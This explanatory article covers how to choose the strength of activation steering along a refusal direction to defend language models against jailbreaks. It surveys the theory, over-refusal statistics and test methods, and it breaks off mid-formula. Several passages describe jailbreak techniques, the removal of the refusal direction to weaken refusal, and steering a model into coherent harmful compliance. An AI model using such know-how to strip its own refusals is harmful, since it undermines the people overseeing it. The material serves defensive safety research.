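# Choosing the strength of activation steering for language model safety

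## Activation steering and how its strength is measured

Activation steering changes how a large language model behaves while it runs, without retraining it or otherwise changing its weights. Software adds a vector to the model's internal activations as it processes a prompt, which shifts the output towards whatever the vector represents, such as a mood, a topic or a habit of flattery. The vector of most interest for safety is one that represents refusal. Developers already train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but some prompts get round that training, and steering offers a further defence. It requires access to the model's internals, so it is available to whoever runs the model but not to a customer who only sends it text.

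Much of the research on steering has focused on which vector to add, and less on how much of it to add, as Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) point out in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. The amount matters because adding too little doesn't produce the intended behaviour, while adding too much makes the output incoherent.

### The residual stream and the steering vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. The vector starts as an encoding of the token alone. In each layer, an attention block adds information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward block adds the result of further processing.

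h (next layer) = h + attention output + feed-forward output

The activation, h, is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token. In the models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) studied, it is a list of 3,584 or 4,096 numbers. Each layer adds to the stream without overwriting it, so a vector inserted at layer 12 reaches the final layer unless a later layer adds its opposite. The vector also affects what the layers in between compute. After the last layer, the model converts the stream's value into a score for every possible next token.

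Steering rests on a hypothesis, widely held but not proved, that models represent high-level concepts as directions in this space. The usual way to find such a direction is a difference of means. An experimenter runs the model on one set of prompts that show the concept and another set that do not, records h at a chosen layer each time, averages each set and subtracts:

v = (mean h over the first set) − (mean h over the second set)

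The sets can be small. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to find a vector for refusal, and they describe that number as standard. Steering itself is one addition:

h ← h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes the activation towards the concept and a negative one pushes it away.

Suppose that activations had only two dimensions. Two harmful prompts give (5, 0) and (7, 2), whose mean is (6, 1). Two harmless prompts give (2, −4) and (4, −2), whose mean is (3, −3). The steering vector is the difference between the means, v = (3, 4), and its length ‖v‖ is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A cleverly worded harmful prompt gives the activation h = (4, −3), close to the harmless group, and the model is about to answer it. Adding αv with α = 1 moves the activation to (7, 1), near the harmful mean, where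 the model would tend to refuse. With α = 0.5 the activation moves only to (5.5, −1), and with α = −0.5 it moves in the opposite direction, to (2.5, −5). With α = 10 it moves to (34, 37), far from anything the model produces without steering. That point lies almost exactly along v, so it reflects very little of the original prompt.

A refusal direction is a steering vector that makes the model more likely to refuse when added. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found in 13 open chat models that adding it induces refusal even of harmless requests, and removing it weakens refusal of harmful ones. Cheng and colleagues compute the direction by subtracting the mean activation for harmless prompts from the mean for harmful ones. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, use only harmful prompts, contrasting those the model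 refused with those it answered, and call the result the rejection direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares directions for 11 categories of refusal and finds that they point different ways, with refusals on safety grounds closer to one another than to refusals for lack of ability. Steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and refusing too much, so treating refusal as a single direction is an acceptable simplification when choosing α.

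### Why a bare value of α means little

A value such as α = 0.3 means little without the length of v, because steering adds αv to the model's activations and researchers do not agree on how long v should be. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) scales v to length 1 before multiplying it by α. *Steering Awareness* (2025) deliberately keeps the length that results from the subtraction. Raj rescales the vectors for seven behaviours to their average length at each layer. In the two-dimensional example, v scaled to length 1 is (0.6, 0.8), so α = 1 moves h from (4, −3) to (4.6, −2.2), and reproducing the earlier move requires α = 5.

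The lengths of unnormalised steering vectors also vary a good deal between datasets. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that the differences between individual pairs of activations have similar lengths across datasets, but their averages do not, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel. For example, (3, 4) and (3, −4) each have length 5, but their average, (3, 0), has length 3. An unnormalised vector therefore tends to be shorter when the examples of a concept agree less, and the same α then changes the activations less.

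The effect of a given α also depends on how many layers and tokens receive the vector. Cheng and colleagues add it at one layer, to every prompt token and every generated token. *Steering Awareness* also adds it at one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, but only to the last token of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues steer every layer at every token. Since the residual stream carries each addition forward, thirty small additions in roughly the same direction can combine into a large one, even though the α for each layer is small.

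The effect of a given α also depends on the length of h. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports that this length varies considerably with depth and between model families, so the same α can be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) adds that the length grows with model size, while papers conventionally report strengths in raw units.

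The length of h matters because each transformer block rescales the stream to a standard size before using it, so what the block computes depends mostly on the direction of h + αv. If αv has length 4 and is at right angles to h, adding it turns h by about 11 degrees when h has length 20, but by about 1.5 degrees when h has length 150. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) offers some evidence that direction carries the content. Simple classifiers could detect a concept about equally well whether activations kept their original lengths or were rescaled to a common length, but did little better than chance from the length alone.

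### Relative strength

The remedy is to express the length of the push as a fraction of the length of the activation:

η = ‖αv‖ / ‖h‖

Raj measures the push relative to the mean length of unsteered activations at the layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* measures it relative to the length of each token's own activation, so that every token gets a push in proportion to that length. The two measures nearly agree where activation lengths vary little. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports that in later layers the standard deviation of lengths divided by their mean is at most 0.085 for four main models and 0.146 across eight. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* reports much larger variation for Gemma models than for Llama or Qwen across most layers. In those Gemma layers, a layer average can misstate the relative push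 on a particular prompt.

To carry a setting from one model to another, one computes α = η × ‖h‖ / ‖v‖. The lengths in this table are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Typical ‖h‖ | 20 | 150 |
| ‖v‖ | 5 | 10 |
| η when α = 0.8 | 4 / 20 = 0.20 | 8 / 150 ≈ 0.05 |
| α needed for η = 0.20 | 0.8 | 3 |

Someone who copied α = 0.8 from Model A to Model B would steer at about a quarter of the intended strength. Copying α = 3 from Model B to Model A would be worse, because the added vector would be three-quarters as long as the activation itself. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (Wei, Cayley and colleagues, 2026) gives one example of the range people try in practice. It tested eight relative strengths from 0.05 to 0.5 at each of 28 layers, 224 settings in all. The project was an art installation that steers a small Llama model between calm and stormy prose, so its range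 doesn't show where refusal starts.

Settings with the same η can also have different effects. Raj held η at 0.20, added the vector for one behaviour and measured the change in the others, at seven depths in each of four models. The average change, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.036 near 42% of the way through the model and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths. The vector's direction matters even more than its depth. In a separate test of 109 settings, the steering vectors shifted their target behaviours by 0.124 on average, while random vectors of the same length barely shifted them. Relative strength therefore puts settings on the same scale, but the effect of each setting still has to be tested on the model.

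Differences in notation can also cause confusion. Zhao and colleagues write λ for the multiplier, and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* uses α for the ratio η.

### Two errors that pull α in opposite directions

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse. Zhao and colleagues treat it as a transformation, in which the attacker rewrites a plain harmful request so that the model fulfils the original intent. Some of the attacks they test use role-play. Others use automated search, guided by gradients or genetic algorithms, to find a wording that works. Still others disguise the request by writing it as code, in a cipher, or in a language on which the model has had little training. Within limits, steering more strongly along the refusal direction blocks more attacks of each kind.

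Over-refusal is the opposite error, in which the model declines a harmless request, often because it sounds harmful. Under heavy steering, the model may also decline requests that don't sound harmful. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about who created the Superman cartoon, which a model may decline if it receives the refusal vector on every prompt. Setting α to zero adds no over-refusal, and a large enough α stops nearly every jailbreak, but it is hard to find a value, or a rule for choosing one, that keeps both errors low.

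### Measures and test sets

The usual measure for jailbreaks is the defence success rate, the share of jailbreak prompts that the model refuses, as scored by a language model judge. Other work reports the attack success rate, the share of responses that get past refusal. On the same prompts with the same judge, the two should add up to about 100%. For Cheng and colleagues, a high attack success rate on harmful prompts shows that steering with a negative α has switched refusal off, while a low rate on harmless prompts shows that steering with a positive α has switched it on.

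The compliance rate measures over-refusal. It is the share of harmless but harmful-sounding prompts that the model answers in full. Sheng and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, without steering. It refused about 21% of jailbreak prompts, averaged over seven attacks, and complied with 97.2% of the harmless ones. In a model like this, a higher α could greatly increase refusal of jailbreak prompts but also greatly reduce compliance with harmless ones.

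Studies often use the same few test sets. AdvBench and JailbreakBench are collections of harmful requests, and researchers often feed those in AdvBench into attack methods to produce jailbreaks. XSTest and OKTest contain harmless questions that sound harmful. OR-Bench contains similar prompts, but Zhao and colleagues use it to build their method rather than test it. AlpacaEval checks ordinary instruction-following. A judge compares the steered model's answers with the original model's, so a win rate of 50% means no loss of quality. GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems) can reveal damage to reasoning that a count of refusals would miss.

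### Four ways of setting the strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of a transformer, the steering strength at which a given word becomes most likely differs between prompts. This is a reason to let α vary, and methods differ mainly in how much they vary it.

Fixed-strength steering uses the same α for every prompt. Methods that refine the vector, for example by subtracting the part that causes false refusals, are usually fixed-strength too, because they still add the refined vector for every prompt. Gated steering runs a detector on each prompt and adds the vector, at a fixed α, only if the detector classifies the prompt as harmful.

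Position-based methods compute α for each prompt from the position of its activation along one or more directions. Zhao and colleagues use a linear formula, α = w × p + b, where p is the prompt's position along the refusal direction and w and b are fitted beforehand. Steering is stronger for prompts that lie further on the side away from refusal.

Learned steering replaces the fixed vector with the output of a trained matrix or network. Sheng and colleagues train a matrix Δ so that Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector for harmful ones, then add λΔh to the activation h. The size of the added vector therefore depends on the prompt, but someone still has to choose the multiplier λ.

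## How a model's behaviour changes as the strength rises

Taimeskhanov and colleagues give what is, to their knowledge, the first mathematical account of how a model's behaviour changes as α rises from zero. They calculate the exact response to steering in a much simpler model, then check whether real language models follow the same curves.

### The simplified model

The simplified model's vocabulary is divided into concepts that share no tokens. In one example, it has nine tokens: a, b and c form one concept, A, B and C form another, and three Greek letters form the third. A context (the text so far) contains tokens from only one concept, such as "aab" or "ABB", but the next token can come from any concept. Each token is more likely after a context from its own concept. For example, c has the same probability after every context made up of a, b or c, and a lower fixed probability after all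 other contexts.

The model has one vector h for each context and multiplies it by a matrix W to get a score for every token. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model has no layers, attention or normalisation. Training can set each h to any value, on the assumption that a large language model is flexible enough to fit almost any set of probabilities.

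Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume that training has succeeded completely, so that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its data. This is realistic for such a small problem, since the training loss in a trial run reached about 1.3318 and the lowest possible value was about 1.3317. Real language models fit their data less exactly. The researchers also acknowledge that real text mixes concepts and that an abstract concept rarely corresponds to a fixed list of words.

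### How steering reweights the next token

The effect of steering on a token z depends on a quantity that Taimeskhanov and colleagues call its log-odds:

M(z) = (mean of log p(z) over contexts that show the concept) − (mean of log p(z) over contexts that do not)

M(z) compares how common a token z is in the two sets of contexts that produce the steering vector. It is positive if the token is more common where the concept is present. In the simplified model, every token of the target concept has a positive M, and every other token has an M of zero or below.

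The rule for steering takes only a few steps to derive. The scores are W times h, so adding αv to h adds αWv to the scores. Since v is the difference between two means of h, Wv is the difference between two means of scores. In a perfectly trained model, the score of a token is log p(z) plus a constant that is the same for every token, so the entry of Wv for token z is M(z) plus another such constant. The softmax ignores constants added to every score. The steered score is therefore log p(z) + αM(z), and taking exponentials gives:

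p_α(z) = p(z) × exp(αM(z)) / (sum of the same product over all tokens)

Steering multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM(z)) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The multipliers depend on the steering vector and α, and the prompt determines only the starting probabilities, p(z).

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model is about to answer a harmful prompt and its first word can only be "Sure", "Sorry" or "cannot". "Sure" has a probability of 0.90 and M = −2, "Sorry" has 0.09 and M = 1, and "cannot" has 0.01 and M = 2. At α = 1 the products are 0.90 × e⁻² ≈ 0.122, 0.09 × e ≈ 0.245 and 0.01 × e² ≈ 0.074. Their sum is 0.440, so the probability of "Sorry" becomes 0.245 / 0.440 ≈ 0.56. The same calculation gives the other rows.

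| α | "Sure" | "Sorry" | "cannot" | Either refusal word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.0002 | 0.005 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.0004 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

### Most tokens rise and then fall

"Sorry" becomes more likely at first and then less likely, even though it is a refusal word and the steering is towards refusal. The reason is that tokens compete for a total probability of 1. Differentiating the rule gives:

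rate of change of p_α(z) = p_α(z) × (M(z) − average M)

The average M is taken over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. It always increases with α, because steering moves probability towards tokens with a higher M. A token's probability rises while its M is above the average and falls once the average exceeds its M. In the example, the average starts at −1.69 and reaches 1, the M of "Sorry", when α is about 1.40. The probability of "Sorry" peaks there at 0.62, then falls as probability shifts to "cannot".

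Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that every token follows this pattern except those with the highest M, which keep rising, and those with the lowest, which keep falling. Tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower α than tokens inside it. In some range of α, therefore, unrelated words are becoming less likely, words for the concept are becoming more likely, and the model still has many words to choose from. The researchers call this range a "sweet spot". Above it, probability concentrates on the few tokens with the highest M, so a model steered hard enough in the example would produce only "cannot".

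### The target concept follows an S-shaped curve

The last column of the table gives the total probability of the refusal words, which never falls. It rises slowly from 0.005 to 0.10, jumps to 0.72 and then levels off near 1. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the total probability of the target concept always follows an S-shaped curve like this one, though the curve may be stretched unevenly along the α axis. The slope depends on how far the average M of the target tokens exceeds the average M of the other tokens.

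The position of the curve depends on the prompt. In the example, the total probability of the refusal words reaches one half at α ≈ 0.70. If a better jailbreak raises the starting probability of "Sure" to 0.99, with "Sorry" at 0.009 and "cannot" at 0.001, and the values of M stay the same, the total reaches one half only at α ≈ 1.44. At α = 1, the model would start with a refusal word 72% of the time on the first prompt and 19% of the time on the second. The proof mentioned in the previous section, that the best α varies between prompts, relies on this difference in starting probabilities.

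If all of a non-target concept's tokens have a lower M than every token outside it, the concept's probability falls steadily as α rises. If its tokens have neither the highest nor the lowest M, its probability approaches zero as α becomes very large in either the positive or negative direction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues say that the probability in this second case returns to its unsteered value, but the limit in their theorem is zero.

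### The cost grows with the square of α

The last result concerns the general quality of the model, measured by cross-entropy. This is the average of −log p for the token that actually comes next in a body of text, so a lower value means better prediction. For small α, steering increases it by approximately:

½ × (variance of M) × α²

The variance is over tokens drawn from the model's unsteered predictions, averaged over all contexts in the training data. There is no term in α alone because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of cross-entropy, where a small step in either direction raises it very little. The variance appears because steering changes probabilities only to the extent that M differs between tokens. If every token had the same M, the multipliers would all be equal and cancel.

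In the first example the variance of M is about 0.87, so the formula gives 0.44α². At α = 0.1 this is 0.0044, close to the exact value of 0.0048. Doubling α to 0.2 raises the exact value roughly fourfold, to 0.021. The approximation is much worse at α = 1, where it gives 0.44, about half the exact value of 0.87.

When α is small, the benefit of steering grows in proportion to α and the loss of quality in proportion to α², so weak steering can help while barely reducing quality. At α = 0.1, the chance of a refusal word in the example rises from 10% to 13% with almost no loss of quality. Against the better jailbreak, it rises only from 1% to 1.4%, because that prompt starts on the flat part of the S-shaped curve. A strength that barely reduces quality may therefore do little against the prompts that matter most.

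### At very large α the prompt stops mattering

The simplified model leaves out normalisation, which real transformers apply at the start of every block and again before the final scores. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove separately that when α is very large, the last normalisation leaves essentially only the direction of v. The final residual stream is the sum of the original activation h, the steering push αv, and everything the later blocks add in response. Each of those blocks normalises its input first, so the amount it adds stays within a fixed limit however large α becomes. The push grows without limit, so it eventually becomes much larger than the other terms and sets the direction of the sum. The last normalisation then removes the sum's length.

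In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, v = (3, 4). If two prompts have activations (4, −3) and (−5, 2), scaling these to length 1 gives (0.80, −0.60) and (−0.93, 0.37), which point in very different directions. Adding 100v before scaling gives (0.61, 0.79) and (0.59, 0.81), which are both close to (0.6, 0.8), the direction of v. The model would then give nearly identical scores to the possible next tokens after either prompt.

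At very large steering strength α, a real transformer settles on one set of output probabilities. The steering vector v determines these probabilities, whatever the user asked. Cross-entropy levels off because the output can't become any less related to the prompt. The proof covers steering at every token position, which is the usual practice with refusal vectors.

### How well real models follow the theory

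Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion, including versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral. They steered towards twelve concepts: evil, joy, depression, apathy, humour, impoliteness, lying, optimism, sycophancy, mathematics, coding and medicine. For each concept a separate model, Gemma 3 12B, wrote 500 passages showing it. The main experiments contrasted these with 500 passages that the steered model produced from an empty prompt.

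As predicted, most of the eight most likely next tokens at α = 200 rose in probability to a peak and then fell as α increased, while a few kept rising. With steering at the middle and late layers, these tokens were mostly related to the concept, such as "happiness" and "laughter" for joy. They were less often related with steering at early layers. In the simplified model, the tokens with the most extreme M dominate at large α. This also held for steering at the last layer, but generally not at an intermediate one.

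The most consistent result was for cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text. In every model, it was lowest around α = 0, rose as α moved away from zero in either direction, and levelled off at large α. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also fell as steering towards evil grew stronger.

The S-shaped curve held less reliably, and the paper describes the prediction as "more often true than false" across its additional tests. These tests sampled 32 responses to each of 12 prompts at each strength and used Gemma 3 12B to check whether the concept was present. Curves were erratic with steering at early layers, less consistent for Llama 2, and less clean for difficult concepts such as lying. At some strengths the most likely next token was a dash or a full stop, so the text degenerated without expressing the concept.

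The judge caused another failure. When the team steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the measured presence of evil rose, dipped and rose again. The first rise occurred because the judge wrongly counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. Giving the judge a more precise instruction, with examples of what not to count, removed most of that rise. In the main tests, the judge accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense. A high point on those curves therefore shows that the vector made the model use words linked to the concept, but not that the answer was useful.

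Taimeskhanov and colleagues open their paper with the example of a model asked to run a harmful command, but refusal was not among the twelve concepts. Applying their results to refusal is therefore an inference, and it calls for care because a refusal is more a decision about the request than a set of words. "I can help you with that" and "I cannot help you with that" differ in one word, and a model can refuse politely without using any word from a typical list of refusal words. However, the reweighting rule doesn't depend on dividing the vocabulary into concepts. It requires only that the model be well trained and that its scores change in proportion to the vector added. The second condition holds exactly in the simplified model but may not hold exactly in a real transformer, which has many layers between the steering and the scores.

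### How refusal steering takes effect inside the model

Cheng and colleagues traced what happens in those layers when the vector represents refusal. They studied three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and measured how much each connection between components contributed to the change in the response. About 10% of the connections (900 of 8,790 in Gemma 2 2B) were enough to recover 85% of the effect. In two of the models, they also compared vectors obtained by different training methods and found that the vectors worked through largely the same connections.

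Steering's effect through attention comes mostly from changes to the information that attention copies between tokens. An attention block has several heads, each of which selects which earlier tokens to read from and then copies information from them. To separate the two steps, Cheng and colleagues recorded which tokens each head read from in the unsteered model and forced the steered model's heads to read from the same ones. This weakened steering by only 8.83% on average. Holding the copied information at its unsteered values weakened it by 64%, and removing the vector's direct contribution to the feed-forward blocks weakened it by 45%.

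The steering vector therefore mainly changes what the attention heads pass on, and has little effect on which parts of the prompt the model attends to. The direct part of that change is the steering vector multiplied by the head's own matrix, so it points in the same direction for every prompt and varies only in size. For some heads, this contribution corresponds to recognisable words. One head in Gemma 2 2B, for example, consistently promotes words like "forbidding" and "prohibition".

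This gives some support to the simplified model's assumption that a refusal vector adds a similar push on every prompt. The support is limited because the feed-forward blocks also matter, and their response isn't proportional to their input. Cheng and colleagues also did not compare different strengths. They traced connections only on prompts where steering had reversed the model's response, so their results don't explain why it fails on other prompts.

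### When the text falls apart

The theory predicts that strong steering eventually makes the output unrelated to the prompt, but not at which α this happens in a given model. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) measured this in Qwen3.5-27B in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*. Their vector pushes the model towards harmful behaviour rather than refusal. To compute it, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on insecure code, which is known to make a model harmful in unrelated areas too, and took the average difference between the copy's activations and the original model's. They then added the vector to the original model at the first 16 of its 64 layers and gave it the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a test of whether models comply with such requests. A judge model scored each response for coherence from 0 to 100, and a score above 50 counted as a pass.

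At α = 1 all 313 responses passed. At α = 3 only 63 did, and at α = 5 only 4. The average coherence score fell from 94 to 26 and then to 4. Some failed responses were repeated formatting markers, and others were almost empty.

The number of responses that were both harmful and coherent rose from 1 at α = 1 to 27 at α = 2 and 117 at α = 2.5, then fell to 40 at α = 3 and none at α = 5. The counts at α = 1 and α = 5 are almost the same, but the model was still behaving normally at α = 1 and could hardly produce a sentence at α = 5. Cao and colleagues warn against reading the result at α = 5 as a return to safe behaviour.

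The same mistake is possible when the vector represents refusal. A model that produces gibberish in response to every jailbreak has an attack success rate of zero, but it hasn't refused anything and is useless to other users. A test of strong steering needs a separate coherence check, and its judge has to distinguish a refusal from a response that merely contains nothing harmful.

Cao and colleagues tested only five strengths and do not claim to have found a universal optimum. They added a vector at each of sixteen layers, so the effects added up. When they steered just four layers near the middle of the same model at α = 3, 23% of responses were both harmful and coherent in their main comparison, and 34% were in a separate comparison of layers. The figure for the first sixteen layers was 13%.

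The effect also depended on the vector. When a vector made in the same way from examples of secure code was added to those four middle layers at α = 3, all 313 responses were coherent and none were harmful. Cao and colleagues didn't scale the vectors to a common length, so the secure-code vector may have done less damage simply because it was shorter.

### Prompts that respond differently or move the wrong way

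In the simplified model, prompts differ only in the starting gap between the log-probability of a refusal and that of an answer. By the reweighting rule, steering changes this gap by α × (M(refusal) − M(answer)), which is the same for every prompt. Steering towards refusal can therefore be too weak to make the model refuse a particular prompt, but it never makes refusal less likely.

Real models break this rule. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* describes an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2024), who steered Llama 2 7B and Qwen 14B on multiple-choice questions about a wide range of behaviours. The vector had a strong effect on some questions and hardly any on others, and on a significant portion it made the intended answer less likely, an effect they call "anti-steerability". Part of the explanation is that models favour certain answer labels, such as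 A over B or Yes over No, even if the training examples are balanced. Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model also tended to be hard to steer in the other, which suggests that the problem comes largely from the behaviour and the examples used to represent it.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* looked for signs that steering would be unreliable across 36 such datasets in Llama 2 7B. Steering was more reliable when the differences between individual pairs of activations pointed in similar directions and the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering vector. The paper concludes that steering is unreliable when a single straight direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. In that case the right direction may vary from prompt to prompt, and changing α can't correct the direction. It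 also suggests that the strength needed may vary widely between prompts, in which case adjusting α for each prompt would help.

An average over prompts can hide these differences. In the invented example below, a positive number means the model prefers to refuse, and a negative number means it prefers to answer. All three prompts are jailbreaks with the same starting point.

| | No steering | Change per unit of α | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
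|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | −2 | +3 | +1 | +4 | +7 |
| Prompt B | −2 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Prompt C | −2 | −1 | −3 | −4 | −5 |
| Average | −2 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

At α = 3 the average is positive and steering appears to have worked. Prompt A needed less than a third of that strength, so steering disturbs it far more than necessary. Prompt C is now further from a refusal than it was without steering, and a higher α would move it further still.

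The multiple-choice experiments give some reason for concern about prompts like C, though they don't show how common such prompts are among jailbreaks. Tan and colleagues found that vectors carried over best to new kinds of prompt when the model already showed the target behaviour without steering. When a jailbreak succeeds, the unsteered model doesn't show that behaviour, and the prompt is often worded differently from the plain requests used to build the vector.

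No single α suits prompts as different as A, B and C. Computing α separately for each prompt, as position-based methods do, can push A less strongly than B, but it helps with C only if the method can also reverse the push or change its direction.

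## Tuning one fixed strength, and what it costs

Fixed-strength steering can't suit all prompts equally, but it is the simplest steering defence to build, and researchers use it as a baseline for more complicated ones. To build it, the experimenter chooses the layer and token at which to measure the refusal vector, then how much of the vector to add.

### Choosing the layer and token

Later studies often measure the vector with a procedure from Arditi and colleagues. The procedure records h for 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, at every layer and on each token after the user's request. These tokens belong to the chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Because they come after the whole request, attention can carry information from all of it to them. Each combination of layer and token gives one difference of means, so a model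 with 32 layers and five such tokens gives 160 candidate vectors.

Arditi and colleagues then test every candidate direction on 32 more prompts of each kind. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the three scores they use. The bypass score measures how much the model still refuses harmful prompts with the candidate direction removed from its activations. The induce score measures how much it refuses harmless prompts with the direction added. The KL score, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much removing the direction changes the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts, and is zero when they don't change.

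The winner is the candidate with the lowest bypass score among those that have an induce score above 0, have a KL score below 0.1 and come from the first 80% of the layers. The last condition excludes layers where the direction could interfere with converting activations into words. The scores in this example are invented.

| Candidate | Layer (of 32) | Bypass | Induce | KL | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
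| A | 12 | −6 | 3 | 0.04 | Chosen |
| B | 14 | −8 | 2 | 0.25 | Fails on KL |
| C | 10 | −7 | −1 | 0.03 | Fails on induce |
| D | 28 | −9 | 4 | 0.05 | Fails on layer |
| E | 16 | −4 | 5 | 0.02 | Passes, but has a higher bypass score than A |

The bypass and induce scores both compare the probability that the reply's first token is one that typically opens a refusal, such as "Sorry", with the probability that it is any other token. A score above zero means that the model is more likely than not to open with a refusal. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) makes a separate list of refusal tokens for each language, using opening tokens that are common in replies to harmful prompts but not in replies to harmless ones. Scoring 160 candidates this way takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write out any replies. However, a model that opens with "Sorry"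 and then gives the harmful answer still gets a high refusal score.

The procedure doesn't tune α. Arditi and colleagues add the difference of means at its original length, which amounts to α = 1. This length has a simple interpretation:

(mean h for harmless prompts) + v = (mean h for harmful prompts)

At the layer and token where v was measured, α = 1 therefore moves the average harmless prompt exactly onto the average harmful one. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, it moves (3, −3) to (6, 1).

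This selection method suited Arditi and colleagues, who wanted to show that a single direction controls refusal, but it is a poor way to set up a defence. The induce condition selects vectors that make the model refuse harmless prompts, which a defence should avoid. The KL condition limits the damage from removing the direction, but not from adding it. Using the vector against jailbreaks requires a separate search for α.

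### Searching for α

Experimenters usually choose α with a sweep. They run the steered model at several values of α and record how many jailbreak prompts it refuses, how many harmless prompts it answers and whether its text is coherent at each value. A grid search also varies the layer. Wei and colleagues used one to score 224 combinations of layer and relative strength for their art installation.

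Grids take a lot of compute if the model has to write full responses. Sheng and colleagues' tests include 700 jailbreak prompts (seven attacks on 100 requests), 250 safe questions from XSTest and 200 mathematics problems. That makes 1,150 responses for each setting and 257,600 for a grid of 224 settings, without counting AlpacaEval. First-token scores can reduce the number of full tests by ruling out settings that have little effect, but not those that are too strong, because a response can begin with a proper refusal word and then turn into nonsense.

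The prompts used to choose α should also differ from those used to report the results. Otherwise α may partly reflect quirks of the test prompts, and the error rates will look better than they would on new prompts. Sheng and colleagues keep separate training, validation and test sets, and remove from the first two any prompt that is identical or close in meaning to a test prompt.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend first finding the largest α at which the text has not yet degenerated, then choosing the α below that limit that has the greatest effect without reducing quality more than the developer will accept. If the effect keeps rising with α, as it does for the target concept in their simplified model, this is the largest α with an acceptable loss of quality. If the measured effect peaks at a smaller α, they recommend using that value instead.

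Their formula for the cost of weak steering shows how the budget limits α. Cross-entropy rises by about ½ × (variance of M) × α², so a budget of b allows:

α ≈ √(2b / variance of M)

Quadrupling the budget therefore only doubles α. The variance in the previous section's three-word example was about 0.87, so a budget of 0.01 allows α ≈ 0.15. This raises the chance of a refusal word from 10% to 15%.

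A developer building a defence would probably define the acceptable loss in terms that users notice. For example, they might let compliance with harmless questions fall by two percentage points and accuracy on GSM8K by one. Setting several such limits is safer than setting one, because the same kind of vector can damage different abilities in different models.

### The training examples are a poor guide

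Predicting how well a vector will work from the examples used to build it would avoid much of this searching. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested this idea on 50 behaviours, ranging from double spacing and talking like a pirate to deception and imitating Marie Curie. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that encourage it and five that encourage the opposite or neutral behaviour, and combined each prompt with 20 questions. They recorded Llama 3.1 8B's activations at layer 15, took the difference between the means for the two sets of prompts, and added it back at the same layer with multipliers from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the responses from 0 to 100 on the behaviour, coherence and relevance to the question.

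As the multiplier increased, behaviour scores generally rose, peaked and then fell, while coherence and relevance dropped sharply. A minority of behaviours, mostly related to formatting, benefited from stronger steering. A multiplier that works for one behaviour therefore won't reliably work for another.

The separation between the positive and negative examples did not predict which vectors would work. Its correlation with the average behaviour score was −0.045 (p = 0.756), and it explained 0.2% of the variation in scores. With only 50 behaviours, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so the result rules out a strong relationship but not a weak one. Bas and Novak also describe the separation once as a difference between activations and once as a difference between the examples' behaviour scores. Their categories include deception, manipulation and sycophancy, but not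 refusal.

This finding appears to conflict with *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which found steering more reliable when the two kinds of activation were well separated along the vector. The two findings may be compatible, because how much two groups overlap depends on how scattered each group is as well as on the distance between their means. Widely scattered groups can overlap even when their means are far apart.

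Bas and Novak also found that vectors built from more examples could take higher multipliers before quality collapsed, and they illustrate this with a vegan persona. They conclude that collecting more examples matters more than finding very different ones. Part of the effect may simply come from the length of the vector, which they report shrinks as the number of examples grows. If each example's difference is the true vector plus random noise, the average over n examples has a length of roughly:

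√(‖true v‖² + noise variance / n)

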